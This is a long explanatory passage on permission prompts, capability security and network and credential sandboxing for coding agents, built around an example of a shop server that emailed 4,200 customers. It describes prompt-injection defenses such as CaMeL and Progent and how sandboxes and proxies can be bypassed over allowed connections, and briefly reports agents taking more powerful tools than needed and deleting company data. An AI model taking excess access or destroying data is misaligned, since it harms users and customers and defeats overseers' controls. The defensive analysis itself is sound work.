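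The new rule does not affect ordinary internet access, so an Android 17 phone may ask before an app contacts a nearby printer but not before it contacts a remote server. Even the printer may not trigger a prompt, because the permission belongs to the "nearby devices" group, and Android does not ask again if the user has already given the app another permission in that group, such as one for Bluetooth.

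The second case is tracking. Since 2021, Apple has required apps to get permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. This permission comes closer to covering what happens to data after it leaves the phone, but the phone can only partly enforce the user's answer. If the user refuses, iOS withholds an identifier that advertisers use to recognize the device. iOS can't monitor what a company does with other data on its servers, so Apple has to rely on its rules for developers.

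### What a prompt at the moment of sending would say

Suppose the developer's laptop asked for permission the way a phone does. The table compares what she might have seen under different designs, all invented for this example.

| When the system asks | What the prompt says | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| When she first sets up the project | The shop can use the internet | She accepts, and the mails go out months later |
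| The first time the shop sends mail | The shop wants to send email | She accepted while chasing the delivery problem, so no prompt appears now |
| At each new connection | `node` wants to connect to the mail provider | She may wonder why and stop it |
| Before each mail | The recipient and the subject | She probably stops at the first unfamiliar name |
| Before a batch of mails | The shop is about to email 4,200 customers | She refuses |

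Asking at first use would have failed for the same reason her allow rule did. If the system had asked for access to email while she was investigating the delivery problem, she would have been right to approve it. A permission that lasted only for that session would have expired long before the queue handler existed. Android has offered one-time permissions for location, the camera and the microphone since version 11.

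The last prompt in the table follows advice from Felt and colleagues, who recommend that warnings describe risks instead of resources, for example by replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". In the same way, "Email 4,200 customers" states a consequence that the developer would have to work out herself from "connect to the mail provider", which names only a resource.

The operating system could not produce that prompt by itself. It can identify the process and usually the address it is connecting to, but the contents of the connection are encrypted, so it can't read or count the recipients. The shop's own mail code or the mail provider could supply this information, although the mail code receives one notice at a time and might not have the total without first counting the queue.

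Asking at use also requires a way to show the prompt. Flutter is Google's toolkit for building apps, and its guide *Request local network permissions on Android* warns that the part of an app that opens network connections can't display a permission prompt. Without permission, the connection fails, so the app must ask beforehand. A server that an agent starts in the background has no window for a prompt either, so something outside it, such as the harness, would have to notice the connection attempt and ask the developer. Codex does roughly this when its sandbox blocks a connection.

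A good prompt might still not be enough. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, most testers approved commands whose danger was visible in the text. The developer might still not have read the prompt, even though she would have had two advantages over the testers: the customers were real, and a prompt that appeared only when the shop was about to send mail would have been rare on her laptop.

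### How far a laptop is like a phone

The phone studies depend on the operating system's control over a short list of resources. Wijesekera and colleagues, following earlier work by Felt and others, considered just 12 permissions worth a prompt while an app runs. An app has to use a system function to send a text, so the system can recognize every attempt. There is no comparable list for programs run from a developer's shell, which can reach databases, payment services, cloud accounts and anything else for which they find a key. To the operating system, most of these look like ordinary encrypted connections, so an email to a customer looks much like a package download.

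A phone's permission system would not have detected the shop's emails either, because phones control what is sent over the internet hardly more than laptops do. An Android app needs a permission to send texts through the phone's own service, but to send 4,200 emails through a provider's web interface it needs only `INTERNET`, which Android grants at installation without asking the user.

A phone also identifies which app is making a request. Android does this by running each app as a separate user with its own permissions. On the developer's laptop, the process that contacts the mail provider is `node`, the program that runs all her JavaScript projects. If she allowed `node` to send mail for one project, she would be allowing it for all of them, unless the system could distinguish between them.

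The two systems also protect different people. Phone permissions mostly protect the user from apps written by strangers, and the user who answers the prompt is usually the one harmed by a wrong answer. In the shop, the developer or her agent wrote the code, and the people at risk were customers who would never see a prompt. She could not decide based on her own tolerance for risk alone, as someone can when sharing their location.

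The picker seems the most useful idea to borrow. For a test, the shop could have a field where the developer enters the one address that should receive mail, and entering it would give permission to send. She would know where the mail was going, and the permission would not depend on an answer she gave months ago. But a picker on a phone works because the app has no other route to the device. The shop's server could ignore the field, read the real key from `.env` and connect to the mail provider directly.

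## Capability security: limiting what a process can reach

A field for a test address would be enough if the shop's server had no other way to send mail. Capability security is a way of building systems with this kind of limit. A program starts with access to nothing outside itself and can use only what someone gives it. Operating-system researchers developed the idea in the 1960s for large computers that many people shared. In the shop's case, the developer starts the server without a mail key, so there is no need to predict what the server would do with one.

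### Two ways to open a file

These two Unix commands both print the file `notes.txt`:

```
cat notes.txt
cat < notes.txt
```

When a user runs `cat file`, the shell passes the filename to `cat`, which calls on the operating system to open the file. The system allows this because `cat` runs under the user's account, so it would also let `cat` open any other file she can read, including her passwords. When she runs `cat < file`, the shell opens the file and hands it to `cat` already open. `cat` doesn't receive the filename and doesn't need permission to open anything.

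The first command relies on *ambient authority*, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". A process gets this authority from the account it runs under, without anyone granting it for the task. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy.

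A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The open file in the second command is close to one. "Unforgeable" means that a program can't make up a capability the way it can make up a file name. It has to create the resource or receive the capability from a program that already holds it. In early designs, the system kept a list of capabilities, called a C-list, for each computation. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a stretch of memory or a printer, and recorded what the computation could do with it, for example read but not write. A program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it couldn't refer to an object that wasn't there.

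Like a capability, the shop's mail key lets whoever holds it send mail, but it is ordinary text that any program able to read it can copy. Most capability systems prevent such copying by keeping capabilities apart from ordinary data. On the developer's laptop, every program she starts can read `.env` and open a connection to the mail provider. The server therefore used ambient authority twice, once to read the key and once to connect to the mail provider.

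### The confused deputy

The best-known argument against ambient authority comes from a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls "nearly true". The story takes place in the 1970s at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A user could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output.
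2. The company wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it had the compiler write them to a file named STAT in the same directory. To make this possible, it gave the compiler a license to write any file in SYSX.
3. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The system saw the license and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

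The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, with authority from each. It was supposed to write the debugging output with the user's authority, but it had no way to specify this, and the operating system allowed the write because of the company's license.

Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the license. A reviewer of either change would have had to work out how it affected every place where the compiler wrote a file. The shop's queue handler was also correct as written, but a key that the developer had put on the laptop for another purpose made it dangerous.

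| | Compiler | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Compile a user's program | Check that the new notice works |
| Authority left from another purpose | License to write in SYSX, for the statistics | Real mail key in `.env`, for the delivery problem |
| What the authority acted on | A file name from the user | 4,200 addresses from the queue |
| Harm | Lost billing records | 4,200 unwanted emails |

In both the Tymshare case and the shop's, the target came from one place and the authority from another, and the program combined them. Miller and colleagues consider this separation the main source of confused deputies. Tymshare's user did choose BILL, though, perhaps on purpose, while nobody at the shop chose those customers.

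Tymshare first tried to fix the problem with a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. The rule for when a program could open a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

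### Why nobody has to foresee what the code will do

For the shop, the argument for capabilities runs as follows:

1. A process can affect something outside itself only through a capability it holds.
2. The server starts without a capability for mail, and nothing it can reach will give it one or send mail for it.
3. The server therefore can't send mail.

The argument doesn't mention the queue handler, `MAIL_MODE` or the number of waiting notices. What the program does still depends on all six arguments of the function introduced earlier, but the capabilities put an outer limit on it:

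```
effects ⊆ reach(capabilities)
```

The process can affect only what it can reach, whatever values the six arguments have. The developer can work out that limit from the list of things she gave the process.

Restricting the server's access limits what it can reach without showing what it will do within those limits. If she gave it write access to her copy of the database, it could still empty every table, and she would have to review the code or keep a backup to guard against that.

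Most of the difficulty is in the second step of the argument. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied a version of it in which a customer lets someone else's program work on confidential data and wants to be sure the program can't pass the data on. He called this the *confinement problem*. One sufficient rule is that a confined program may not call any other program, but hardly any useful program could run that way. His more practical rule is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it.

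The shop could easily break this rule. Suppose the server can't reach the mail provider, but the developer has a separate mail process running in another window, with the real key, that sends whatever the server puts in a shared folder. The server can then send mail without having a key. Capability systems handle this by treating access to the other process as a capability too. According to Miller and colleagues, a program in such a system can pass on a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. To find out whether a group of programs is confined, one only has to check whether any chain of references leads out of the group.

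Lampson also described *covert channels*, which nobody designed for communication. For example, a program could vary the computer's speed in a pattern that another program reads as a message. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system. This is a serious limit when a program is written to leak a secret, but it hardly matters for the shop, because an email goes out only if the provider receives a proper request, and a server running a queue won't send one through a covert channel.

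### A mail capability for one test

Starting the server without any means of sending mail would have prevented the accident, but it would also have prevented a realistic test. The developer may want to see the notice in an inbox. She can hand the server a weakened capability, one that can send at most ten messages and only to her own test address:

```
function testMailer(realMailer, testAddress, limit) {
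  let left = limit;
  return {
    send(to, template, product) {
      if (left === 0) throw new Error("No test mails left");
      left = left - 1;
      return realMailer.send(testAddress, template, product);
    },
  };
}

const mailer = testMailer(realMailer, "test@shop.example", 10);
```

The agent's queue handler needs no changes to work with this object, because it still calls `mailer.send` with a customer's address. The object ignores that address and uses the test address. When the server starts, the first ten notices arrive in the developer's test inbox, and the eleventh call fails with an error. She learns that the template works and, from the error, that the queue is much longer than she thought.

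Any code that holds only this object can send at most ten emails, all to her own inbox, so the outcome would be just as harmless if the agent had made a mistake, or if the default were "live" and every setting were missing.

Access to the object is also easy to revoke. Miller and colleagues describe a standard arrangement in which the borrower gets a part that forwards requests, and the lender keeps a linked part that can switch the forwarding off. The developer could do this when the test is over, whereas the key in `.env` kept working for months after she had finished with it.

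Some researchers had offered proofs that capability systems could not take back access. Miller and Shapiro reply in *Paradigm Regained* that these proofs considered only who holds a reference to what. An object between the borrower and the resource, such as `testMailer`, can also restrict access through its own behavior.

In an ordinary Node program, however, this function offers no protection, because the server could still read `.env`, load the mail library and build its own mailer. The real key has to be in a separate process, and the server must have no other way to reach the key or the provider.

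### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that security engineers still use. Three of them explain why a capability suits the shop better than a key on the laptop.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" recommends this mainly because it limits the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle applies even without an attacker. It also reduces the number of programs to audit when a privilege may have been misused. Any program on the developer's laptop that can read `.env`, including every third-party package that the server loads, can email the shop's customers. With `testMailer`, only the process that holds the real key could email them.

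*Fail-safe defaults* means that a program has no access unless someone has given it permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a program fails at once if somebody forgets to grant a permission it needs, but keeps working if somebody forgets to forbid something, and that gap can go unnoticed for years. The missing `MAIL_MODE` line was a mistake of the second type, and it caused no trouble until there was a handler for the notices.

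*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder advise suspicion of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An allow rule for `npm start` is such a remembered result. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) finds the same weakness in agents, which can make lasting changes based on an approval that was valid only earlier in the run.

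*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents usually start from the opposite default. Once installed, they inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and they treat text from repositories and issue trackers as harmless.

### From Capsicum to Deno

No mainstream desktop system works entirely this way, but several systems let a program give up its ambient authority or start without it.

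**Capsicum** adds capabilities to Unix. Robert Watson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Google presented it in 2010, and it is now part of the FreeBSD operating system. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then makes a system call to enter *capability mode*. From then on it can't open a file by its full path or connect to a new network address. It can use only what it already has open or later receives from another process. Each open file can carry a list of permitted operations, such as reading but not writing. The program can't leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in that mode too.

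If the shop's server opened its templates, its database connection and its port for web browsers, then entered capability mode before processing the queue, the call to `mailer.send` would fail when it tried to connect to the provider. If the server had connected to the provider before entering capability mode, it would keep that connection.

**SHILL** is a scripting language from researchers at Harvard, published in 2014. Each script comes with a *contract* that lists the capabilities it needs and what it may do with each. SHILL enforces the contract, and runs ordinary programs that the script starts in a sandbox with only the capabilities the script gives them. In simplified notation, a contract for starting the shop might be:

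```
start_shop needs:
  project    directory, read only
  database   local copy, read and write
  port 3000  accept connections
```

An approver could judge a list of what the server can reach much better than the command `npm start`. If mail isn't on the list, the server can't send any, and the approver knows this without reading the code.

**Deno**, an alternative to Node for running JavaScript, gives a program no access to files, the network or environment variables unless the user allows it, usually with command-line flags. For example, `--allow-read=templates` lets the program read the `templates` folder. Deno isn't a full capability system, because its permissions apply to the whole process. If the shop's own code can read `.env`, so can every package it loads. A program allowed to start other programs can also escape the limits, because Deno doesn't restrict what those programs do.

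**WASI**, the standard interface through which WebAssembly programs use files and other system resources, is closer to the original idea. A program starts with only the resources its host passes in. If the host passes in one open directory, the program can't refer to files outside that directory. The shop is an ordinary Node application, though, and moving it to WASI would take far more work than adding a back-in-stock notice.

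### Limits on an agent's tool calls

Researchers have also applied these ideas to agents, mostly as a defense against prompt injection. No filter reliably catches every malicious email that an assistant reads, so the assistant is safer if it cannot do what the attacker asks.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second reads untrusted text, for example to find an address in some meeting notes, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. An instruction hidden in the notes could supply a false address, but it couldn't add a step to the program. The policy could also stop a confidential document from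 going to that address.

The CaMeL paper calls the labels capabilities, though they are attached to data and aren't references that a program uses to act. It tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat, with malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, while an agent without the defense completed 84%.

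Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and check its tool calls against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for instance that a chat message may go only to "alice". The system blocks any call that matches no rule. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text.
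2. As the agent learns more, the model may propose new rules.
3. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not.
4. If they only remove permissions, the change takes effect at once. If they add any, someone has to approve it.

An attacker who fools the model can therefore make it ask for more access but can't get that access without approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of the changes needed approval. The table shows how often attacks succeeded under different settings.

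| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First rules only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every added permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every added permission | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first rules, which the model wrote from the request alone. The 0% result depends on a reviewer who judges the requests well, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives reason to doubt that reviewers will. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

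These results don't carry over to the shop. Shi and colleagues write that they check tool calls because all of an agent's external effects occur through them. An email assistant's tool call is a good place to check because it contains the recipient and the text. The coding agent's call contains the shell command `npm start`, and even a rule that allows only this command would let the 4,200 emails through. CaMeL would have a similar problem because its interpreter tracks data between tool calls, but not inside a program that a call starts.

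*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same distinction in one of its ten principles, "Mediate effects, not interfaces." It proposes that permissions describe what may happen during a task rather than which tools the agent may call. For the shop, this means checking every attempt to send mail, whichever program in the chain makes it.

Tool-call rules can still set what access a command starts with. *Authority Is Not a String* proposes a harness in which each agent has its own capabilities, because a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different powers. An agent that writes a template and another that runs the tests could then start processes with different access.

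### Someone must still decide what to hand over

A capability system enforces access decisions that somebody has to make. If the developer routinely gave the real mail key to every process she started, capabilities would not have helped.

Language models aren't yet reliable at deciding what a process should be allowed to reach. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks and asked which files the agent would need to read, write or execute for each. People had checked the correct answers, and test programs determined whether the task still worked under the permissions the model chose and whether an attack also worked.

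The models left out files that the task required and included sensitive ones that it didn't, often on the same task. More reasoning time only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, including either too many files or too few. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first reasons through the task and lists everything that might be needed, then checks whether each entry is necessary. For models that tended to include too few files, this raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

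The shop would be a hard case for such a model. Its loader reads `.env`, so a model that carefully traced what `npm start` needs would probably grant access to the whole file, including the mail key. The process should be able to read other lines of the file but not the key, which a policy for whole files can't specify.

Agents also tend to take more power than they need when it is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool was enough. Six of the 11 models tested chose the more powerful one in over 30% of cases.

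A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions, meaning a set from which nothing can be removed without blocking the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook, had more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. The Microsoft sets always authorized different operations, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

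Even so, this decision is easier than approving an edit. The developer has to decide whether checking a notice requires the power to email customers, which she could answer immediately without working out what the server will do on her laptop. If she withholds too much, the server usually stops with an error and she can add what is missing.

She could even settle the question by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for the rule files that give coding agents their standing instructions. It removes a permission that a rule calls for and has the agent retry the task. If the result still passes the tests, the task didn't need the permission, and the tool reports the rule as suspicious. The tests have to be independent of the rule, because otherwise a malicious rule could define uploading a file as part of the task. In the shop, the agent's own test uses a stand-in for the mail system, so it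 would pass without access to mail.

Withholding access burdens the developer. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro warn that a system which grants authority bit by bit can overwhelm its users with dialog boxes. They argue for granting the right amount at the right moment, as the camera button does in user-driven access control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging such systems by how often they wrongly refuse actions and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they stop, though the field has no agreed way to do this yet.

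Companies usually set employees' permissions by job role, since nobody could adjust each person's access for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can use that text to choose the agent's permissions when somebody assigns the task. If the software never gives the agent a credential, the agent can't misuse it, however capable it is.

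### Existing software expects to reach everything

Almost all the software on the developer's laptop was written for ambient authority. Node looks for packages in several folders, packages read environment variables, and the shop's loader opens `.env` by name. Lampson did not claim that a program that works unconfined would still work when confined.

Some programs take much more work to adapt than others. Watson's team changed fewer than ten lines to run `tcpdump`, which prints network traffic, in capability mode, because it opens its input at the start and then only reads and prints. But it could no longer look up the names of the machines it listed, since each lookup needed its own files and connections, so the team moved the lookups to a helper process. They added about 400 lines to adapt the compression program `gzip`.

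Agents don't always work well under restrictions either. *Permission Denied* (2026) runs existing tests of coding agents under limits on network access, files and privileges. The operating system enforces the limits, and every process the agent starts inherits them. Agents that hit one of these limits tended to continue until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, when they could have stopped early.

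Hardy was skeptical of systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions. He wrote that some of them suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. He believed that capabilities had to be the foundation, and built the operating system KeyKOS that way. He reported that it was usually smaller than comparable systems because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

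Few developers will change operating systems for this, but the shop can limit the server as a whole from outside, without making every function inside it follow capability rules. To run a test, the server needs the project's files, the local database and a port on the laptop. The developer could give it a copy of `.env` without the mail key, without changing the code. The loader would still choose "live" and the handler would still try to send 4,200 notices, but the provider would reject them all.

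This removes only one piece of ambient authority. The server could still find the key if she had also saved it in her shell's profile file, so she would have to remember where she had saved every copy. A limit enforced by the operating system, like those in Capsicum or *Permission Denied*, doesn't depend on her memory in the same way.

### Tasks that need to send mail

Some tasks require dangerous permissions. A developer who asks an agent to notify customers about a recall has to give it a way to contact them, and a mistake within that permission can do as much harm as it would with no permission system. Shi and colleagues place attacks that use only the calls a task requires outside the scope of their defense, Progent, which can't stop them.

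The permission can still be much narrower than a mail key. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to make transfers with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. Current web services generally offer the first, although a user's request often implies only the second. For the recall, the equivalent is a capability to send one particular text once to each customer on a fixed list. An agent holding it couldn't write to anyone else, send a second message or use it next month.

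A narrow permission helps only if somebody knows what the task should involve. The shop's production server is supposed to email customers when a product is back in stock, so it needs a capability to do that. If the developer had deployed her three correct edits, the server would have found the same queue and sent the same 4,200 notices, many of them for products that had since sold out. A cap of 100 notices an hour would have given someone time to notice the first complaints, but the developer would have needed to know roughly how many notices go out in a normal hour to choose that number. Somebody would still have had to look at the queue to avoid sending any stale notices.

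## Controlling network connections and credentials

The shop's server needed a connection to the mail provider and a key the provider would accept to email 4,200 customers. If either had been missing, no notices would have gone out, whatever the settings loader chose. Codex and Claude Code can block the connection and withhold the key on an ordinary laptop, without changes to the shop's code.

### How a network sandbox works

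The network part of a sandbox usually combines two things. The operating system cuts the process off from the network, and a *proxy*, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, provides the only way out. Anthropic describes how this works for shell commands in Claude Code:

1. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox. On Linux, the command gets a private network with no link to the real one. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
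2. The same limits apply to every process that the command starts. When `npm start` launches the shop's server, the server has no direct route out either.
3. The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` tell programs where to find it.
4. A program asks the proxy for a connection to a named host, for example `registry.npmjs.org`, and the proxy looks for that name in its lists of allowed and denied domains.
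5. If the host is allowed, the proxy opens the connection and passes the data along. By default it doesn't decrypt the data, so it can't read what the program sends.

An *egress rule* specifies which outside addresses a process may connect to. The harness allows or blocks a command based on its text, before anything runs. An egress rule applies to the running process, so it still holds if a harmless-looking command does more than its name suggests.

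### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

The two products start from opposite positions on a developer's own machine. The table follows their 2026 documentation.

| Where the agent runs | Network access for commands | Access to credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, own machine | None, and Codex asks before running a command that needs it | Commands can read the project's `.env` |
| Claude Code, own machine | Unrestricted, because the sandbox is off | Commands can read whatever the developer can |
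| Codex, cloud | None while the agent works, though setup scripts have full access beforehand | Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts |
| Claude Code, cloud | A built-in list of package registries and other developer sites | Commands can read the environment variables that the user has set |

If the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, its list of allowed domains starts empty, and a command's first connection to a new domain requires a decision. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the command without the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on a Mac refuses to run a command when the system can't enforce the chosen limits.

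It is easier to give Codex too much network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that one setting turns on network access and a separate one turns on the proxy. If a developer turns on only network access, commands go from having no access to having unrestricted access. If she turns on both, commands can't reach any domain until she lists the ones to allow.

By default, GitHub Copilot's cloud agent has a firewall that uses a recommended list of allowed domains. If the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request. A reviewer can then see alongside the diff that the program tried to reach an address outside the list.

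Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code's sandbox as a remedy for approval fatigue. The user sets limits once, and the agent works freely within them instead of asking about each command. Anthropic argues that both file and network limits are necessary. Without network limits, an agent misled by an attacker could send out the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system and regain network access.

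Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

### The shop under three egress rules

Suppose the shop's server runs in a sandbox, can read its copy of the database, and sends its web requests through the proxy. The list of allowed domains then determines what happens to the 4,200 notices.

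If the server has no network access, it starts normally, the loader chooses "live", and the handler tries to send the notices. Every connection fails, so no customer receives anything. The errors may be useful because they show that the shop is trying to send real mail and that the queue is long. But if the shop keeps failed notices in the queue, they will go out the next time someone starts the server outside the sandbox. The developer still has to read the errors and fix the setting.

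If the server can reach some domains but not the mail provider's, the notices also fail to send at first. In Claude Code's manual mode, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the provider's host. This is the only prompt in the shop example that concerns the real effect. It doesn't show who will receive mail or how many recipients there are, but a developer who only wanted to check a notice has good reason to question it. If she answers "Yes", Claude Code allows the host for the rest of the session, so that one answer lets all 4,200 notices through.

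In auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent instead has to list any additional hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. The proxy refuses connections to any other host without asking anyone, and the harness reports the refused host to the agent. The agent can then add that host to its list and rerun the command. If the agent did this in the shop, the classifier would receive `npm start` along with the mail provider's address, which is much more informative than the command alone. The classifier might still approve the command, because an online shop has ordinary reasons to contact its mail provider.

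If the provider is on the list, all 4,200 notices go out without a prompt. The developer could easily have added it herself while investigating the delivery problem, by answering a prompt about the provider's host with "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code would have saved that answer in the project's local settings and applied it in every later session.

An egress rule filters messages by destination, so it can't distinguish a test mail to the developer from an unwanted mail to a customer when both go to the same host. OpenAI points out that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. In the shop, the destination was trustworthy, but the rule would still have let the unwanted mail through. Even a proxy that decrypted the traffic would need a further rule, such as allowing mail from this laptop only to the test address, because all 4,200 requests were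 well-formed and each was addressed to someone who had asked for a notice.

Codex's cloud tasks allow a somewhat finer rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, users can restrict requests to the web methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to fetch information. Codex then blocks other methods, such as POST, even to allowed domains. Mail providers' web interfaces generally accept new mail by POST, so under this rule the shop could have read its delivery records but not sent mail. It would also have blocked the one test mail that the developer might have wanted.

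A list can also allow more than its owner realizes. The default list for Anthropic's cloud sessions includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, where the asterisk stands for any subdomain. Developers need these domains for downloads and cloud services, but Amazon and Google also use them for interfaces that send email. A shop that used Amazon's mail service could therefore connect to it even if nobody had added a mail provider to the list. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures, some of which occurred over permitted connections.

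An egress allowlist could have stopped one of the earlier incidents but not another. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's data with a web request to Railway, so an allowlist without Railway would have blocked the request or led to a prompt. Grigorev's agent needed access to Amazon's cloud to remove the duplicate resources, so any allowlist that let it do the job would also have let it delete the course platform.

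### Keys that can do less

The server needed both a connection and a *credential*, which is a key, password or token that a program presents to show that it may use a service. The developer may only have needed to read the provider's delivery records to investigate the delivery problem. A token limited to reading them would have been enough, and the provider would have rejected any attempt to send mail with it.

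Tokens can also be limited to one environment, so that they work with a test account but not the live one. An expiry date would have helped too. Such limits have to be enforced, however, and PocketOS's token could do far more than the company had intended when creating it.

Many payment and mail services issue *test keys*. The service checks a request made with a test key and responds almost as usual, but charges no card and delivers no mail. If the shop's `.env` had held a test key, the default of "live" would have done no harm on the laptop. The developer could also have checked that the provider accepted the new template, which she couldn't do with the network switched off.

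Another option is a stand-in mail server, which runs on the developer's machine, accepts whatever the shop sends, and displays it in a browser without delivering it. The developer would have found 4,200 notices there and could have read them as customers would have. But the shop has to be configured to use the stand-in, and if that depends on a line in `.env`, the line can be missing just as `MAIL_MODE` was. It is safer to make the stand-in the default and put the real provider's address only in the production server's settings. If someone forgets that setting, customers receive no mail, but the shop can send it later.

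Separate databases for development and production would have prevented the loss in the rebuilt Replit case, where the tests wiped live records. The shop already had this separation, so it would not have helped here. The developer's server used a copy of the database and never touched the production queue, but the copy contained real email addresses. A script that replaced them with invented ones whenever someone copied the database would have protected the customers, even with a working key and an open connection.

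### Proxies that hold the key

A program can use a key without being able to read it. Claude Code's local sandbox can protect credentials in two ways, which the documentation calls "deny" and "mask". Neither applies until the user lists the files or environment variables to protect. Until then, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords.

With "deny", the sandbox makes a file unreadable or removes a variable before the command starts. Removing `MAIL_KEY` from the environment would not have helped in the shop, because the loader reads the key from `.env` after the server has started. Denying access to `.env` would have worked, but the server would also have lost every other setting in the file. OpenAI's Codex documentation includes a similar example rule that makes all matching `.env` files in a project unreadable.

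With "mask", the command receives a placeholder instead of the real key. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to hosts the user has approved for that key. On Linux, the sandbox can replace just the secret part of a file, so the server could still read the other settings in `.env`, but on a Mac it blocks the whole file. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental feature.

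Anthropic's cloud sessions have a similar feature called *network secrets*. The user stores a key and names the hosts it is for. A proxy adds the key to matching requests after they leave the session's virtual machine, so the agent can't accidentally print the key and a malicious package can't copy it.

Masking protects the key from theft but doesn't limit what a program can do with it. If the developer had masked her mail key and approved the mail provider as its destination, the proxy would have inserted the real key into all 4,200 requests. A network secret wouldn't have stopped them either, because adding one for a host generally also lets sessions connect to that host, even if the environment's network setting would otherwise block it.

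A proxy that holds a key can also check the program's requests. The 2025 post describes a Git proxy that checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the session before adding the real token. Anthropic's current documentation describes different limits. The proxy rejects branch deletions and tag pushes, and it gives access through GitHub's API only to repositories attached to the session. It doesn't restrict which branches a push can update, which is left to GitHub's protection rules. Someone would have to write a similar proxy for mail, which could refuse every recipient except the test address.

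Cloud sessions have a simpler advantage in the shop's case because they start from a fresh copy of the repository, without anything that exists only on the developer's laptop. The session would have no mail key, because the project keeps `.env` out of version control, and no queue of 4,200 notices. The agent could start PostgreSQL, a database program that comes with the session, and fill it with a few invented orders.

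The table shows what each measure would have done if the developer had changed nothing else about the shop.

| Measure | What happens after `npm start` | Mails to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Token that can only read delivery records | The provider rejects each notice | 0 |
| Test key | The provider accepts the notices but doesn't deliver them | 0 |
| Stand-in mail server as the default | The notices appear in the developer's browser | 0 |
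| Copy of the database with invented addresses | The notices go to the invented addresses | 0 |
| Separate database with real addresses | The server sends the notices | 4,200 |
| Real key held by a proxy, with the provider approved | The proxy adds the key to each request | 4,200 |

### How much agents lose under restrictions

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, measures how much such limits hinder agents doing real work. It tests 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four models from other companies in a harness called Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times under each of three conditions.

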